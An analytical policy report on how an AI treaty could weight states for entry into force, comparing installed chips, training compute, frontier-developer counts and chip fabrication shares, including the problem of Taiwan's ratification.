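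The effect is larger for long tasks. AISI estimates the longest cyber task, measured in hours of a skilled human's time, that a model can complete at least 80 per cent of the time. For the best models, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased this length from roughly two hours to 14. In one simulated attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens.

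Running a model with extra compute doesn't improve its results on every task. On a test of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual limit, and AISI found the largest gains on tasks where an agent could check its own work, such as coding and mathematics. Newer models also gained more than older ones, so the gains from training a model and from running it with more compute add to each other.

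Two states with identical training runs can differ greatly in what they can do. If Arland and Borvia have the same model but Arland has 20 times as many chips to run it on, Arland can use 20 times as many tokens on each task or run 20 times as many copies. The two states would have equal weights if weights were based on training compute, while a count of installed chips would capture most of the difference.

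### Private figures and divided runs

Outsiders can't measure a training run from satellite images. They estimate its size from chips, prices and the model's behaviour, and their estimates can be far off. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic trained its Opus 4 models with 3 × 10^26 operations in an 8-bit format on hardware equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. After the disclosure, Nesov halved the hardware estimate and now thinks Anthropic probably used 16-bit numbers. The treaty would also have to state how to convert between 8-bit and 16-bit operations.

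Errors of this size matter if they affect one country more than another. Suppose outsiders estimate that one state's developers used 80 per cent of the world's training compute, and their figures for every other state are correct. The state's true share would be 67 per cent if its developers used half as much compute as estimated, and 50 per cent if they used a quarter as much.

Public databases also miss models that developers have not released, so a table built from published models would leave out some of the runs that matter most. In November 2026 Anthropic had an internal model that scored 186.3 on the company's capability index, against 179.4 for its best released model, according to 凤凰网, and OpenAI also had an unreleased model.

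Companies may become more open. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers regularly publish figures on several subjects, including how they divide up their compute. The company also plans to give outside evaluators access like that of its own risk staff. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI has promised to admit evaluators as well. But both companies are American, and better figures from one country would not be enough to calculate each state's share reliably.

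Even with full records, negotiators would have to decide which state to credit for a training run, because a company can do the pre-training in one country and the reinforcement learning in another. Suppose an Arland company trains one model using 7 units of compute at home and 5 in Borvia. If the treaty divides the run by location and then applies a cut-off of 10 units, neither state gets any weight, although the run used 12 units in total. To avoid this, the treaty would have to apply the cut-off to the whole run before dividing it. Crediting the state where the company has its headquarters avoids the division, but it gives Arland all the weight even though Borvia's government could also have stopped part of the work.

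Existing databases assign AI systems to countries by the developer's headquarters. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019*, which draws on Epoch AI's data, uses the location of each system's main organisation. This can give odd results for multinational companies. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists the United Kingdom as a country for Gemini 3 Pro because its developer, Google DeepMind, has its headquarters in London, although the parent company is American. A treaty that followed this practice could credit the United Kingdom with some of the world's largest training runs regardless of where the computers were.

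### The national split

Epoch AI's database of notable models is the main public source for national totals of training compute. In *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, Poleg adds up the estimated compute of the models published each year, using data to August 2026, and finds that the United States and China account for nearly all of it. When a model has organisations from several countries, Poleg divides its compute equally between them. Epoch AI's overview, *Geopolitics of AI*, also puts the two countries far ahead of all others in AI development.

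The two countries clearly lead the rest, but the balance between them is uncertain. Poleg's totals include only models for which Epoch AI has a compute estimate, so they omit developers that reveal too little. The American total includes companies such as Anthropic, whose compute outsiders have tended to overestimate. The figures for 2026 are incomplete, and one large model published late in the year could change them.

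Estimates of states' shares of compute depend heavily on the missing numbers. AI Info Trend's *2026 AI Index*, a summary of Stanford University's annual report, gives 50 leading models for the United States in 2025, 30 for China and 5 for South Korea. If the average Chinese model had used as much compute as the average American one, China would have had 37.5 per cent of the two countries' total. If it had used a tenth as much, China would have had about 6 per cent. A large gap in compute per model is plausible, since DeepSeek-V3 took only about a thirtieth of 10^26 FLOP.

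If the two countries hold nearly all the compute, the larger holder must have at least close to half. Under the 55 per cent threshold that Kyoto and Paris used, the treaty could not enter into force without that country, because any state with more than 45 per cent could block it. Drafters who also wanted to make China indispensable would have to set the threshold above 62.5 per cent in one of these cases and above 94 per cent in the other. To know which case applies, they would need figures from the companies' private records.

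## Should states be weighted by the number of frontier developers based there?

Drafters could avoid relying on the companies' private records by weighting each state by the number of frontier developers headquartered there. Developers make the decisions that a treaty would govern, such as when to begin a training run and whether to release the model, and the important developers are few and well known. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) covers 95 notable AI models from 2025, 42 of them from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba.

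A count also gives full credit to developers that achieve a lot with few chips. The president of Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, said in Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) that the company concentrated on efficiency because it couldn't just add more compute. A weight based on chips would largely leave out such a company. But a count works only if negotiators can agree on which companies are at the frontier, and small changes in the definition produce very different totals.

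### Who is at the frontier

California's SB 53, now law, defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations of compute, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. Most of the law's duties fall only on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Legislators raised this revenue threshold from $100 million to meet opponents' concerns, according to the California State Assembly analysis. Negotiators deciding who gets a veto over a treaty would face far more pressure than those legislators did.

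It isn't clear which companies SB 53 covers. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates five to eight and names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, but it also says that no current model reaches the law's threshold of 10^26 operations, which would mean the law covers nobody. Epoch AI estimates that two models from xAI, which Brookings doesn't name, are well above the threshold, with Grok 3 at 3.5 × 10^26 and, more speculatively, Grok 4 at 5 × 10^26. It puts OpenAI's GPT-5 below the threshold, at 6.6 × 10^25. Most leading developers no longer disclose enough to determine whether they are covered, so the number of American frontier developers could be anything from one upwards.

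Lowering the cut-off to 10^25 would add OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba, whose Qwen3-Max took an estimated 1.5 × 10^25. DeepSeek, whose V4 Pro took 9.7 × 10^24, would fall 3 per cent short of the cut-off.

A treaty could weight states by AI capability instead. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many test results into one score, and the table gives the best score for each of nine leading developers in Epoch AI's data from June 2026.

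| Developer | State | Best model | Score | Points behind the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | 0 |
| Anthropic | United States | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | 0.3 |
| Google | United States | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 6.2 |
| Meta | United States | Muse Spark | 154.6 | 6.7 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 | 8.1 |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.2 | 152.7 | 8.6 |
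| Moonshot | China | Kimi K2.6 | 151.4 | 9.9 |
| DeepSeek | China | V4 Pro | 149.7 | 11.6 |
| xAI | United States | Grok 4.3 Beta | 148.9 | 12.4 |

xAI, the one developer that Epoch's estimates place clearly above California's line, comes last.

The third option is to adopt a list that someone else already keeps. Stanford HAI names 20 organisations that produced notable models in 2025, using a database that Epoch AI's staff curate by hand. The list includes Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek, but also universities and South Korea's LG.

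| Definition | United States | China | South Korea | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 7 points of the best score | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Within 10 points | 4 | 3 | 0 | 43% |
| Within 13 points | 5 | 4 | 0 | 44% |
| At least two notable models in 2025 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 47% |
| All 20 organisations on Stanford's list | 8 | 11 | 1 | 55% |

The last row includes one university in Hong Kong, which Stanford lists separately from China.

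So China could have no weight or more than half the total, depending on a definition that most readers of the treaty would never look at. The choice between a seven-point and a ten-point limit matters most. Many Chinese developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of eight points since January 2026, so a ten-point limit includes the typical leading open-weight model but a seven-point limit doesn't.

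The index is also too imprecise to determine which developers count as frontier. Meta is inside the seven-point limit and Alibaba is outside it, but their scores differ by only 1.4 points, and Epoch AI's uncertainty range for Alibaba's model runs from 150.8 to 160.4. Epoch recalculates all the scores together when new results arrive, so a model's score can change even if the model doesn't. Epoch also warns that developers can tune models to the tests, and sees some evidence that open-weight developers do this more aggressively, which would inflate Chinese developers' scores.

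The set of frontier developers changes with the test used. In March 2026 the Arena ranking, in which people vote on models' answers, had Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI within 25 points of each other, with Alibaba 54 points behind the leader and DeepSeek 79, according to Stanford HAI. By the autumn, a ranking on work tasks in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* had Anthropic at 1,866, Meta at 1,857 and Moonshot at 1,856, with margins of error of about 26 points, which put Moonshot level with the best in the world. If the treaty ranked developers by how much their models are used, the American count could even be zero. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported in July that Chinese companies made all five of the most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI systems.

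### Which state gets the credit

Even a famous developer such as Google DeepMind can be hard to assign to a state. In 2022, DeepMind in London and Google's own researchers in the United States were separate developers, and Epoch AI credits DeepMind's Chinchilla model to the United Kingdom and Google's PaLM to the United States. Google merged the two groups in 2023. Epoch's tables of models to the end of 2025 list Google DeepMind under both countries, but its June 2026 table lists the same Gemini models under the United States alone. The United Kingdom therefore went from having one developer to sharing one to having none, and the last change came from an editorial decision by Epoch.

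Any of the three answers is defensible. Google could overrule the London office, but the British government has authority over the people who work there. Stanford HAI uses another rule for its national totals. It credits a model to every country where an author's institution is based, so a model from institutions in two countries counts twice.

xAI raises a smaller problem. Epoch's index names it as the developer of Grok, but Epoch AI's research on data centres describes xAI's Colossus 2 site as belonging to SpaceX. Both companies are American, so the national total is the same either way. A treaty that listed developers by name would still need a rule for successors, or a company could leave the list by merging with one that wasn't on it.

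The word "developer" is also vague when companies build on each other's models. Fortune reports that the American company Cursor used Moonshot's Kimi to help build its coding agent, Composer 2, and that Thinking Machines, also American, used Kimi to generate some early training data for its Inkling model. If Composer 2 scored within ten points of the best model, the treaty would need a rule for whether it counted toward the United States' total or as another Moonshot model.

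This would let a government easily inflate its count. Z.ai lets anyone download and modify GLM-5.2, which is within ten points of the best score. A government could pay ten small companies to fine-tune it slightly and then report ten frontier developers. The British company Stability AI did something similar in 2023, though not to inflate a count, when it fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 into Stable Beluga 2, which scores 116.6 on Epoch's index against 113.6 for the original. Counting only developers that train models from scratch would prevent this, but drafters would then have to say how much borrowed data or code a developer may use.

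### Small numbers, large jumps

Only seven developers fall inside the ten-point limit, so each counts for 14 per cent of the total. The table starts from that count and changes one thing at a time. It uses a 55 per cent threshold, so any state with more than 45 per cent can block entry into force by not ratifying.

| Change | United States | China | Elsewhere | Indispensable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
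| None | 57% | 43% | 0% | United States |
| DeepSeek gains 1.6 points | 50% | 50% | 0% | Both |
| Two American developers merge | 50% | 50% | 0% | Both |
| Moonshot moves to Singapore | 57% | 29% | 14% | United States |
| Treaty counts Google DeepMind as British | 43% | 43% | 14% | None |

The oddest case is the merger, in which two American companies pool their staff and chips, probably becoming more capable, and China gains a veto as a result. Splitting a company, by contrast, increases its home country's weight. If Alibaba divided its AI laboratory into two companies that both stayed within ten points, China would have four of the eight developers and the same veto, without training anything new.

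If the treaty assigns developers to states by registered headquarters, a developer could move with little more than paperwork, much as shipowners register ships under flags of convenience. Moonshot could register in Singapore and give it the weight while its researchers stayed in China and its models ran on the same rented chips. Requiring a developer's main research staff to be in the state would make moving more expensive, but someone would then have to count staff, who also work in several countries.

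The limit moves whenever a developer sets a new record. If the best score rose by two points, the lower edge of the ten-point band would rise to 153.3, just above Alibaba's score. All three Chinese developers would drop out, and China's share would fall from 43 per cent to zero. Epoch AI measures an average rise of 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a two-point rise takes about seven weeks. GPT-4 held the top score for roughly a year, but no later model has held it for much more than three months.

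A fixed compute cut-off has the opposite fault, since it lets in more and more developers. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, found two public models above 10^26 FLOP in April 2025 and forecast 45 to 148 by the end of 2028. Their median forecast stays at 14 to 16 new models a year if the cut-off is instead a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run. They counted models, and one developer can make several, but the comparison suggests that a moving cut-off would keep the list of developers to a manageable length, though the names on it would change.

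Drafters could prevent most of these manoeuvres by freezing the list as of a past date, but the list would then become outdated. In September 2023, a government institute in the United Arab Emirates released Falcon-180B, which scores 14.5 points below the original GPT-4. A list with generous criteria drawn up that month would have given the Emirates a frontier developer, but none of Stanford's 20 organisations for 2025 is Emirati.

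### Secret projects

A count of known developers gives no weight to unannounced projects. Companies made 87 of the 95 models in Stanford's 2025 tally, and academic institutions took part in most of the rest. A military laboratory that trained a model and published nothing would not appear in that tally. Its model would also have no score on Epoch's index, which requires results on at least four tests. Even a publicly described system can lack a score. Epoch's table lists Google DeepMind's unreleased AI Co-Mathematician without one.

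SB 53's "large" tier would miss a government laboratory for another reason: a laboratory that sells nothing has no revenue. This is reasonable in a law that aims most of its duties at the largest AI companies, but it is a serious gap in a treaty meant to stop a dangerous race. A state could keep its most advanced work in a ministry and count as having no developers while the treaty binds its rivals. Installed chips are a better measure, since even a secret programme needs a building and electricity.

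### Giving developers different weights

A plain count gives OpenAI and Moonshot equal weight even though their best scores in June were almost ten points apart. Weighting each developer by its index score, to account for capability, only lowers China's share from 43 to 42 per cent, because the scores of the seven developers within ten points of the top are all between 151 and 161.

The scale has no natural zero. Epoch AI set it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and calls absolute values meaningless by themselves. China's share would be 34 per cent if drafters counted only the points above 140, and 19 per cent if they counted only those above 150.

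A better formula uses only the distance between scores:

$$w = \sum_d 2^{(C_d - C_{\max})/h}$$

Here *C*_d is the best score of developer *d*, *C*_max is the best score of any developer, and *h* is the number of points behind the leader at which a developer's weight halves. Five points is a plausible value for *h*, because when Epoch launched the index, a gain of five points roughly matched a doubling in the length of task a model could complete. With that value, OpenAI counts as 1, Google as 0.42 and Moonshot as 0.25. China's share among the seven is 24 per cent, and adding DeepSeek and xAI raises it only to 27 per cent, so where the list stops matters much less.

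The formula makes the jumps less abrupt, but somebody has to choose *h*. If *h* is ten points instead of five, China's share among the seven is 33 per cent. The formula also doesn't stop a government from inventing developers. Ten lightly modified copies of GLM-5.2 would together weigh three times as much as OpenAI.

Revenue would be harder to fake than a count of developers, because sham developers would have few customers. But weighting by revenue would give China very little weight. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 per cent of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI. Even if those eight firms were the only developers in the world, China's share would be about 9 per cent, and including Google's AI revenue would reduce it further.

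AI revenue reflects a company's business model more than the danger its models pose. A company that gives its model away may earn almost nothing from it, while people all over the world run it on their own machines, where no later order could switch it off. Weighting by revenue would rank that company below one that sells access and can still withdraw it. Google and Alibaba would also have to separate their AI income from their advertising and cloud income. SB 53 avoids this by counting the revenue of the whole corporate group, which is good enough for deciding whether a company is large. In a treaty weight, the same rule would count Google's advertising revenue as AI development.

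## Should states be weighted by the chips they manufacture?

Chip output looks like a steadier weight than a count of developers, because a company can merge, split or re-register within weeks, while an advanced chip factory takes years to build and stays where it is. But no state makes an AI chip alone. Companies in at least four places usually contribute to each one, so drafters would have to decide which states to credit.

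### From design to finished chip

An AI chip begins as a design, files that specify how billions of transistors connect. According to Stanford HAI, Nvidia's chips provide over 60 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, and Google's and Amazon's chips provide much of the rest. Huawei's share is small but growing. The three American companies own no advanced chip factories and pay other companies to make their chips.

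A factory, or fab, builds the chip in layers on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer, using light to project the pattern of each layer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV machines, but their mirrors come from Germany and their light sources from California.

The fab then cuts the wafer into logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations. According to Scher and colleagues, TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips. Most AI chips are made with versions of its five-nanometre process, which probably only two or three plants can run.

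The logic die gets its data from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies. SK Hynix had 50 per cent of the HBM market in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33 per cent and the American company Micron 18 per cent, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). In the last step, packaging, TSMC mounts the logic and memory side by side on a slab of silicon with very dense wiring.

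| Stage counted | Leading companies | Place with the most weight | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon | United States | Well over 60% |
| EUV machines | ASML | Netherlands | 100% |
| Logic fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan | Up to 90% |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung | South Korea | 83% |
| Packaging | TSMC | Taiwan | Most |

The memory row lists each company's share under its home country. Micron makes much of its memory in Taiwan and Japan, so counting by factory location would remove most of the American share. Taiwan's share of logic is a little below TSMC's because TSMC also operates a fab in Arizona.

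It can be unclear whose output a chip is. Huawei designed its 910C in China, but a teardown cited by Epoch AI found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. China, Taiwan and South Korea could each claim the 910C as their output.

### Why the stages don't add up

As a compromise, the treaty could divide each chip's weight among the production stages in proportion to their cost. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that memory made up about two-thirds of component costs for the four leading American designers by the end of 2025. Korean companies had 79 per cent of the market for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the last quarter of 2025. If the four designers bought their memory in the same proportions, South Korea would get about 53 per cent of the weight and Taiwan would get at most a third.

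Such weights would change with prices. Memory made up only about half of component costs at the start of 2024, so the same Korean market share would have given South Korea a weight of 40 per cent. A memory shortage that raised prices would increase South Korea's weight even if the country shipped no more memory.

Adding shares also misdescribes what each place could do by staying outside. One country's emission cuts can replace another's, but extra logic dies can't replace missing memory. If *L*, *M* and *P* are the numbers of chips for which the world has enough logic, memory and packaging, then

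$$\text{chips made} = \min(L, M, P)$$

Suppose the world has enough logic for 10 million chips, packaging for 8 million and memory for 6 million. It can make only 6 million chips, because each chip needs all three. Output would fall to about 1 million if South Korea withheld 83 per cent of the memory or if Taiwan withheld 90 per cent of the logic. Either country could therefore make a plan for chip production fail, whatever share a cost formula gave it.

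Weighting states by the scarcest stage of production would fit this arithmetic better, but the weights would be unstable. Epoch AI found that packaging limited production in late 2024 and early 2025, and that memory then became the bottleneck, probably until the end of 2027. The largest weight would therefore have moved from Taiwan to South Korea in about a year.

The simplest workable rule is to measure each chip in H100-equivalents and credit the full amount to the place that fabricated the logic die, since that die does the calculations the unit measures. This rule gives South Korea and the Netherlands far too little weight, but any two governments applying it to the same chip would reach the same answer.

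### A treaty about chips

States that make chips control future supply, which matters while the world's stock of AI chips is growing fast. A treaty that limits how many chips exist, or who may buy them, would fail if a large chip-making state stayed outside it and sold to anyone who could pay.

Article VI of the MIRI draft is this kind of agreement. Inspectors would follow new AI chips from fabrication through testing, packaging and assembly until an operator installed them in a declared cluster. A factory that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Parties would normally refuse to sell chips or chip-making machines to states outside the treaty. The Executive Council could also cap the world's annual chip production.

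Under the article, members could generally sell chips to each other, but they would need the consensus of the Council to transfer chip-making machines, even to other members. Scher and colleagues explain that the rule for machines is stricter because a chip is useful for only a few years, while a factory can go on producing, and because a state might join, build up a chip industry and then leave.

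Chip output directly measures the activity that Article VI restricts, much as consumption of ozone-destroying chemicals did in the Montreal Protocol. If Taiwan stayed outside the treaty, inspectors would see only about a tenth of new advanced logic chips. Drafters who cared most about the rule on machines would have to weight states by the lithography machines they make instead, which would make ratification by the Netherlands indispensable.

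Chip output is a poor weight for the draft's limits on training. None of the 20 organisations on Stanford HAI's list of notable developers is Taiwanese or Dutch, and only one is South Korean. If a treaty weighted states by logic chip fabrication and required 55 per cent of the total, Taiwan alone could meet that threshold, and a handful of small states could provide the other ratifications needed. The treaty would then enter into force without the United States, which has most of the installed chips, and without China.

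*Keep the Future Human* (2023), a proposal to prevent superintelligence, addresses this by specifying who would negotiate. The United States, China and any other country that hosts advanced chip manufacturing would write the agreement together. The United States and China, the two leading developers of AI, would be included whether or not they made advanced chips.

### Huawei's share

China's output is small by comparison. Epoch AI's median estimates are that Huawei, the country's leading AI chip designer, will make 1.5 million chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. If they were the world's only makers, China would have 20 per cent of the chips. But Huawei's chips would have the computing capacity of 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's that of 23 million, so China would have less than 4 per cent of the capacity. Even with the high end of Epoch AI's range for Huawei and the low end for Nvidia, Huawei's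 capacity would be only 6 per cent of Nvidia's.

Much of Huawei's production still depends on foreign parts or on substitutes for them:

| Huawei chips in 2026 | Memory | Units |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Lower-bandwidth memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Epoch AI expects the foreign stockpile to run out in 2026. It forecasts that Huawei's output could be around 1 per cent of Nvidia's in 2028, about 1 million H100-equivalents against nearly 100 million. This forecast assumes that Huawei uses only Chinese-made HBM, so it is not directly comparable with the earlier figure of 4 per cent. On the same assumption, Huawei's 2026 output would be about half a per cent of Nvidia's, so its domestic supply chain is slowly catching up.

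Huawei's output would remain far below Nvidia's even under assumptions more favourable to Huawei. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much high-bandwidth memory as Chinese makers supplied to it in 2028, which Epoch AI considers implausible, its output would reach about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. In an optimistic case for 2030, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

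Weights based on chip output would therefore give China almost no say over entry into force for the rest of the decade. They would understate its importance to a treaty on training, because Chinese developers also use chips that China imports, smuggles in or rents abroad.

### How fast fabrication moves

TSMC announced in 2020 that it would build in the United States, and its first Arizona fab began volume production in late 2024. The second fab shows how much construction schedules can change. By December 2022, TSMC (2022) had started building it and planned to begin production in 2026. The date later slipped to 2028, but in January 2026 the company moved it up to the second half of 2027 because American customers wanted chips sooner, Focus Taiwan reported.

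A finished fab building is a poor sign of output. TSMC completed the structure of its second Arizona fab in 2025, but equipment was due to start arriving only in the last quarter of 2026 (Chen, 2026, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*). The third fab is due to receive its equipment in September 2027 and to reach volume production by the end of the decade. TSMC broke ground on a fifth on 4 December 2026 without giving a production date, and has only begun early work on a packaging plant (GeekRadar, 2026, *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab*). Until a packaging plant opens in Arizona, dies made there that need TSMC's packaging have to go abroad to become finished AI chips.

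The City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional 100 billion investment in Arizona* says that the announced fabs will eventually hold around 30 per cent of TSMC's capacity at two nanometres and below. If TSMC kept 90 per cent of the market and made 30 per cent of its AI chips there, Taiwan's share would fall to 63 per cent and the United States would gain 27 percentage points. A 55 per cent threshold still could not be met without Taiwan. A shift that large will take years, so a table of fabrication shares would still be nearly accurate after a wait as short as the Paris Agreement's, but might be out of date after one as long as Kyoto's.

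National shares have also been steadier than company shares. According to Counterpoint Research, SK Hynix's share of the HBM market fell from 64 to 50 per cent between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while Samsung's rose from 15 to 33 per cent. South Korea's combined share rose only from 79 to 83 per cent. In chip design, Epoch AI estimates that the total computing capacity of the Google chips shipped by Broadcom doubled in a single quarter of 2026, but this made little difference to the national split because both companies are American.

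TSMC's lead could still shrink. Intel and Samsung both brought two-nanometre devices to market before TSMC in early 2026, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). But so far TSMC's share of all contract chip-making has grown, from 64.4 per cent in 2024 to 69.9 per cent in 2025, Focus Taiwan reported. An earthquake or a blockade is a bigger danger to a table of weights, because either could stop Taiwan's production in a day and a frozen table would still give Taiwan 90 per cent.

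### Few plants, secret figures

Counting manufactured chips would give inspectors far fewer places to visit than counting installed chips. But the plants that make AI chips also make chips for other products. Epoch AI found that the four leading American designers used only about 11 per cent of leading-edge logic wafers in 2024 and 2025. Phones, computers and networking equipment took much of the rest. A state's total output of advanced wafers would mostly measure its trade in those products.

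Company revenue is easier to find but even less suitable. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) gives TSMC 72.5 per cent of contract chip-making revenue, Samsung 5.9 per cent and SMIC, the Chinese company that now makes much of Huawei's logic chips, 5.4 per cent. Those figures include cheap chips for televisions and laptops, and they combine revenue from TSMC's Arizona fab with revenue from its Taiwanese ones.

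Manufacturers don't publish how many AI chips they make for each customer, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* works backwards from estimated chip sales. It adjusts for delays and inventories, then converts the result into wafers and memory using each chip's parts list and an assumed yield, the proportion of dies that work. The data cover TSMC's wafers for four American designers up to the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*, so they don't measure fabrication in China.

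The number of working chips a plant makes depends heavily on its yield, the share of dies that work. A plant that processes 10,000 AI wafers a month, with 60 large dies on each, produces 300,000 working dies at a yield of 50 per cent and 480,000 at 80 per cent. If every plant had the same yield, an error in estimating it would not change the states' shares of production. But SMIC works with older lithography machines and probably loses more dies than TSMC, so a count of wafers would probably overstate China's share.

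Counting HBM would avoid having to separate AI chips from phone chips, because almost all HBM goes into AI. But it would miss half of Huawei's chips in 2026, since the 950PR uses other memory. A better solution might be for an auditor to certify one total per fab, in H100-equivalents, without naming customers. TSMC's customers compete with one another, so they would probably object less to that than to a breakdown by product.

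### Who could ratify for Taiwan?

If states are weighted by the logic chips they fabricate, Taiwan has the largest weight, but it can't join most treaties. Taiwan has its own elected government, currency and armed forces. Its official name is the Republic of China, and its government held China's seat at the United Nations until 1971, when the General Assembly recognised the People's Republic as China's only lawful representative. Beijing claims Taiwan as part of its territory, and Taiwan's government rejects the claim. About a dozen states have formal diplomatic relations with Taiwan.

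The UN Secretary-General receives the ratifications for most global treaties and follows the General Assembly's position on who may join them. When Taiwan tried to accede to the UN convention on discrimination against women in 2007, the Secretary-General returned its papers.

Suppose that Taiwan fabricates 90 per cent of AI chips and, for illustration, that the United States makes 5 per cent, China 4 and everyone else 1. With a 55 per cent threshold, whether the treaty enters into force depends on how it treats Taiwan's share.

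| Treatment of Taiwan's 90% | United States | China | Others | When the treaty can start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan may join and count | 5% | 4% | 1% | Only with Taiwan |
| In the total, but nobody may ratify for it | 5% | 4% | 1% | Never |
| Left out of the total | 50% | 40% | 10% | Only with the United States |
| Credited to Beijing | 5% | 94% | 1% | Only with China |

Leaving Taiwan out of the count lets the treaty take effect, but the states producing the remaining tenth of world output then decide whether the threshold is met, and the most important factories have no obligations. Crediting Taiwan's share to Beijing would follow Beijing's legal position, but Chinese officials don't govern the fabs, so they couldn't admit inspectors or make TSMC obey a production limit. The United States can restrict some of TSMC's sales through its export rules, but that doesn't let it consent to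 a treaty on Taiwan's behalf.

Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement for nuclear inspections in Taiwan, which the International Atomic Energy Agency carries out under a three-way agreement with Taiwan and the United States. Taiwan says it considers itself bound by the principles of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Republic of China signed that treaty in 1968 and ratified it in 1970, while it still held China's UN seat, although Scher and colleagues describe Taiwan as never having signed. The arrangement is a good precedent for getting inspectors into Taiwan's fabs, but a side agreement wouldn't count toward the share of ratifications needed for entry into force unless the clause said so.

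The World Trade Organization avoids the question of statehood by admitting, under its founding agreement, any state or "separate customs territory" with full control of its own external trade. Taiwan joined in January 2002 as the Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu, or Chinese Taipei for short. As a full member, it can count towards a threshold, as it did for the organisation's Trade Facilitation Agreement, which entered into force in 2017 once two-thirds of members had accepted it.

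An AI treaty could admit customs territories in the same way, since they control their own exports, which is much of what a chip agreement requires. The order of joining might matter as much as the name Taiwan joins under. Taiwan applied in 1990 to join the GATT, the WTO's predecessor, but members accepted Beijing's view that China should enter first, and China joined the WTO three weeks before Taiwan. If China insisted on the same order for an AI treaty, it could block the treaty from entering into force with only 4 per cent of output, because Taiwan's 90 per cent couldn't count until China had ratified.

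The Western and Central Pacific fisheries convention, which regulates tuna fishing, lets a "fishing entity" agree to be bound by its regime. The entity sends a written instrument to New Zealand's government instead of the UN. Taiwan, again as Chinese Taipei, takes part in the commission's decisions on this basis. But fishing entities could agree to be bound only after the convention had entered into force, so Taiwan's catch couldn't have helped to meet a threshold.

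A treaty that weighted states by chip fabrication would have to accept that kind of instrument earlier and add the output it covers to the ratifying states' total. It would also need a date after which uncovered output is no longer counted. Otherwise, if Taiwan never submitted its instrument, the treaty would stay out of force, as the nuclear test ban treaty has.

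## What would the same threshold require under each quantity, alone or combined?

A treaty that weighted states by chip output could give Taiwan a veto, while one that counted developers would give it no weight. The American and Chinese shares also vary a good deal between quantities.

| Weighting quantity | United States | China | Taiwan | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installed chips | 72% (71–75%) | 10% (5–15%) | Small | 18% (10–24%) |
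| Compute of the largest training runs | 62–94% | 6–38% | Almost none | Almost none |
| Frontier developers | 57% (40–100%) | 43% (0–55%) | 0% | 0% (0–5%) |
| Chip output, by logic dies | 5% | 4% | 90% | 1% |

The range for installed chips comes from different methods of estimating the same quantity. The range for training compute depends on whether the average leading Chinese model took as much compute as the average American one or a tenth as much. For developers, the range comes from different definitions of "frontier", so better data would not narrow it. In the last row, only Taiwan's figure is an estimate, and the split of the remaining tenth is only illustrative.

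### Who must ratify at 55, 75 and 90 per cent

A state is indispensable if its share of the quantity exceeds 45 per cent under a 55 per cent threshold, 25 per cent under a 75 per cent threshold, or 10 per cent under a 90 per cent threshold. In the next table, "alone" means that the state's own share meets the threshold, although the treaty would still need its minimum number of ratifications.

| Quantity | 55% | 75% | 90% |
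|---|---|---|---|
| Installed chips (US 72%, China 10%) | US alone | US and 3 points from anyone | US, with China and 8 more points, or with everyone except China |
| Training compute, equal average runs | US alone | US and China | US and China |
| Training compute, Chinese runs a tenth the size | US alone | US alone | US alone |
| Developers within 7 points of the best score | US alone | US alone | US alone |
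| Developers within 10 points | US alone | US and China | US and China |
| Developers on Stanford's list | China alone | US and China | US and China |
| Logic dies | Taiwan alone | Taiwan alone | Taiwan alone, only just |

The United States has 72 per cent of installed chips, so it would meet a 55 per cent threshold alone. If the treaty also required 55 ratifications, as the Paris Agreement did, any 54 other states could supply the rest, even if none of them had an AI chip. This defeats the purpose of a weighted threshold, because American ratification could bring the treaty into force without any of its rivals having joined.

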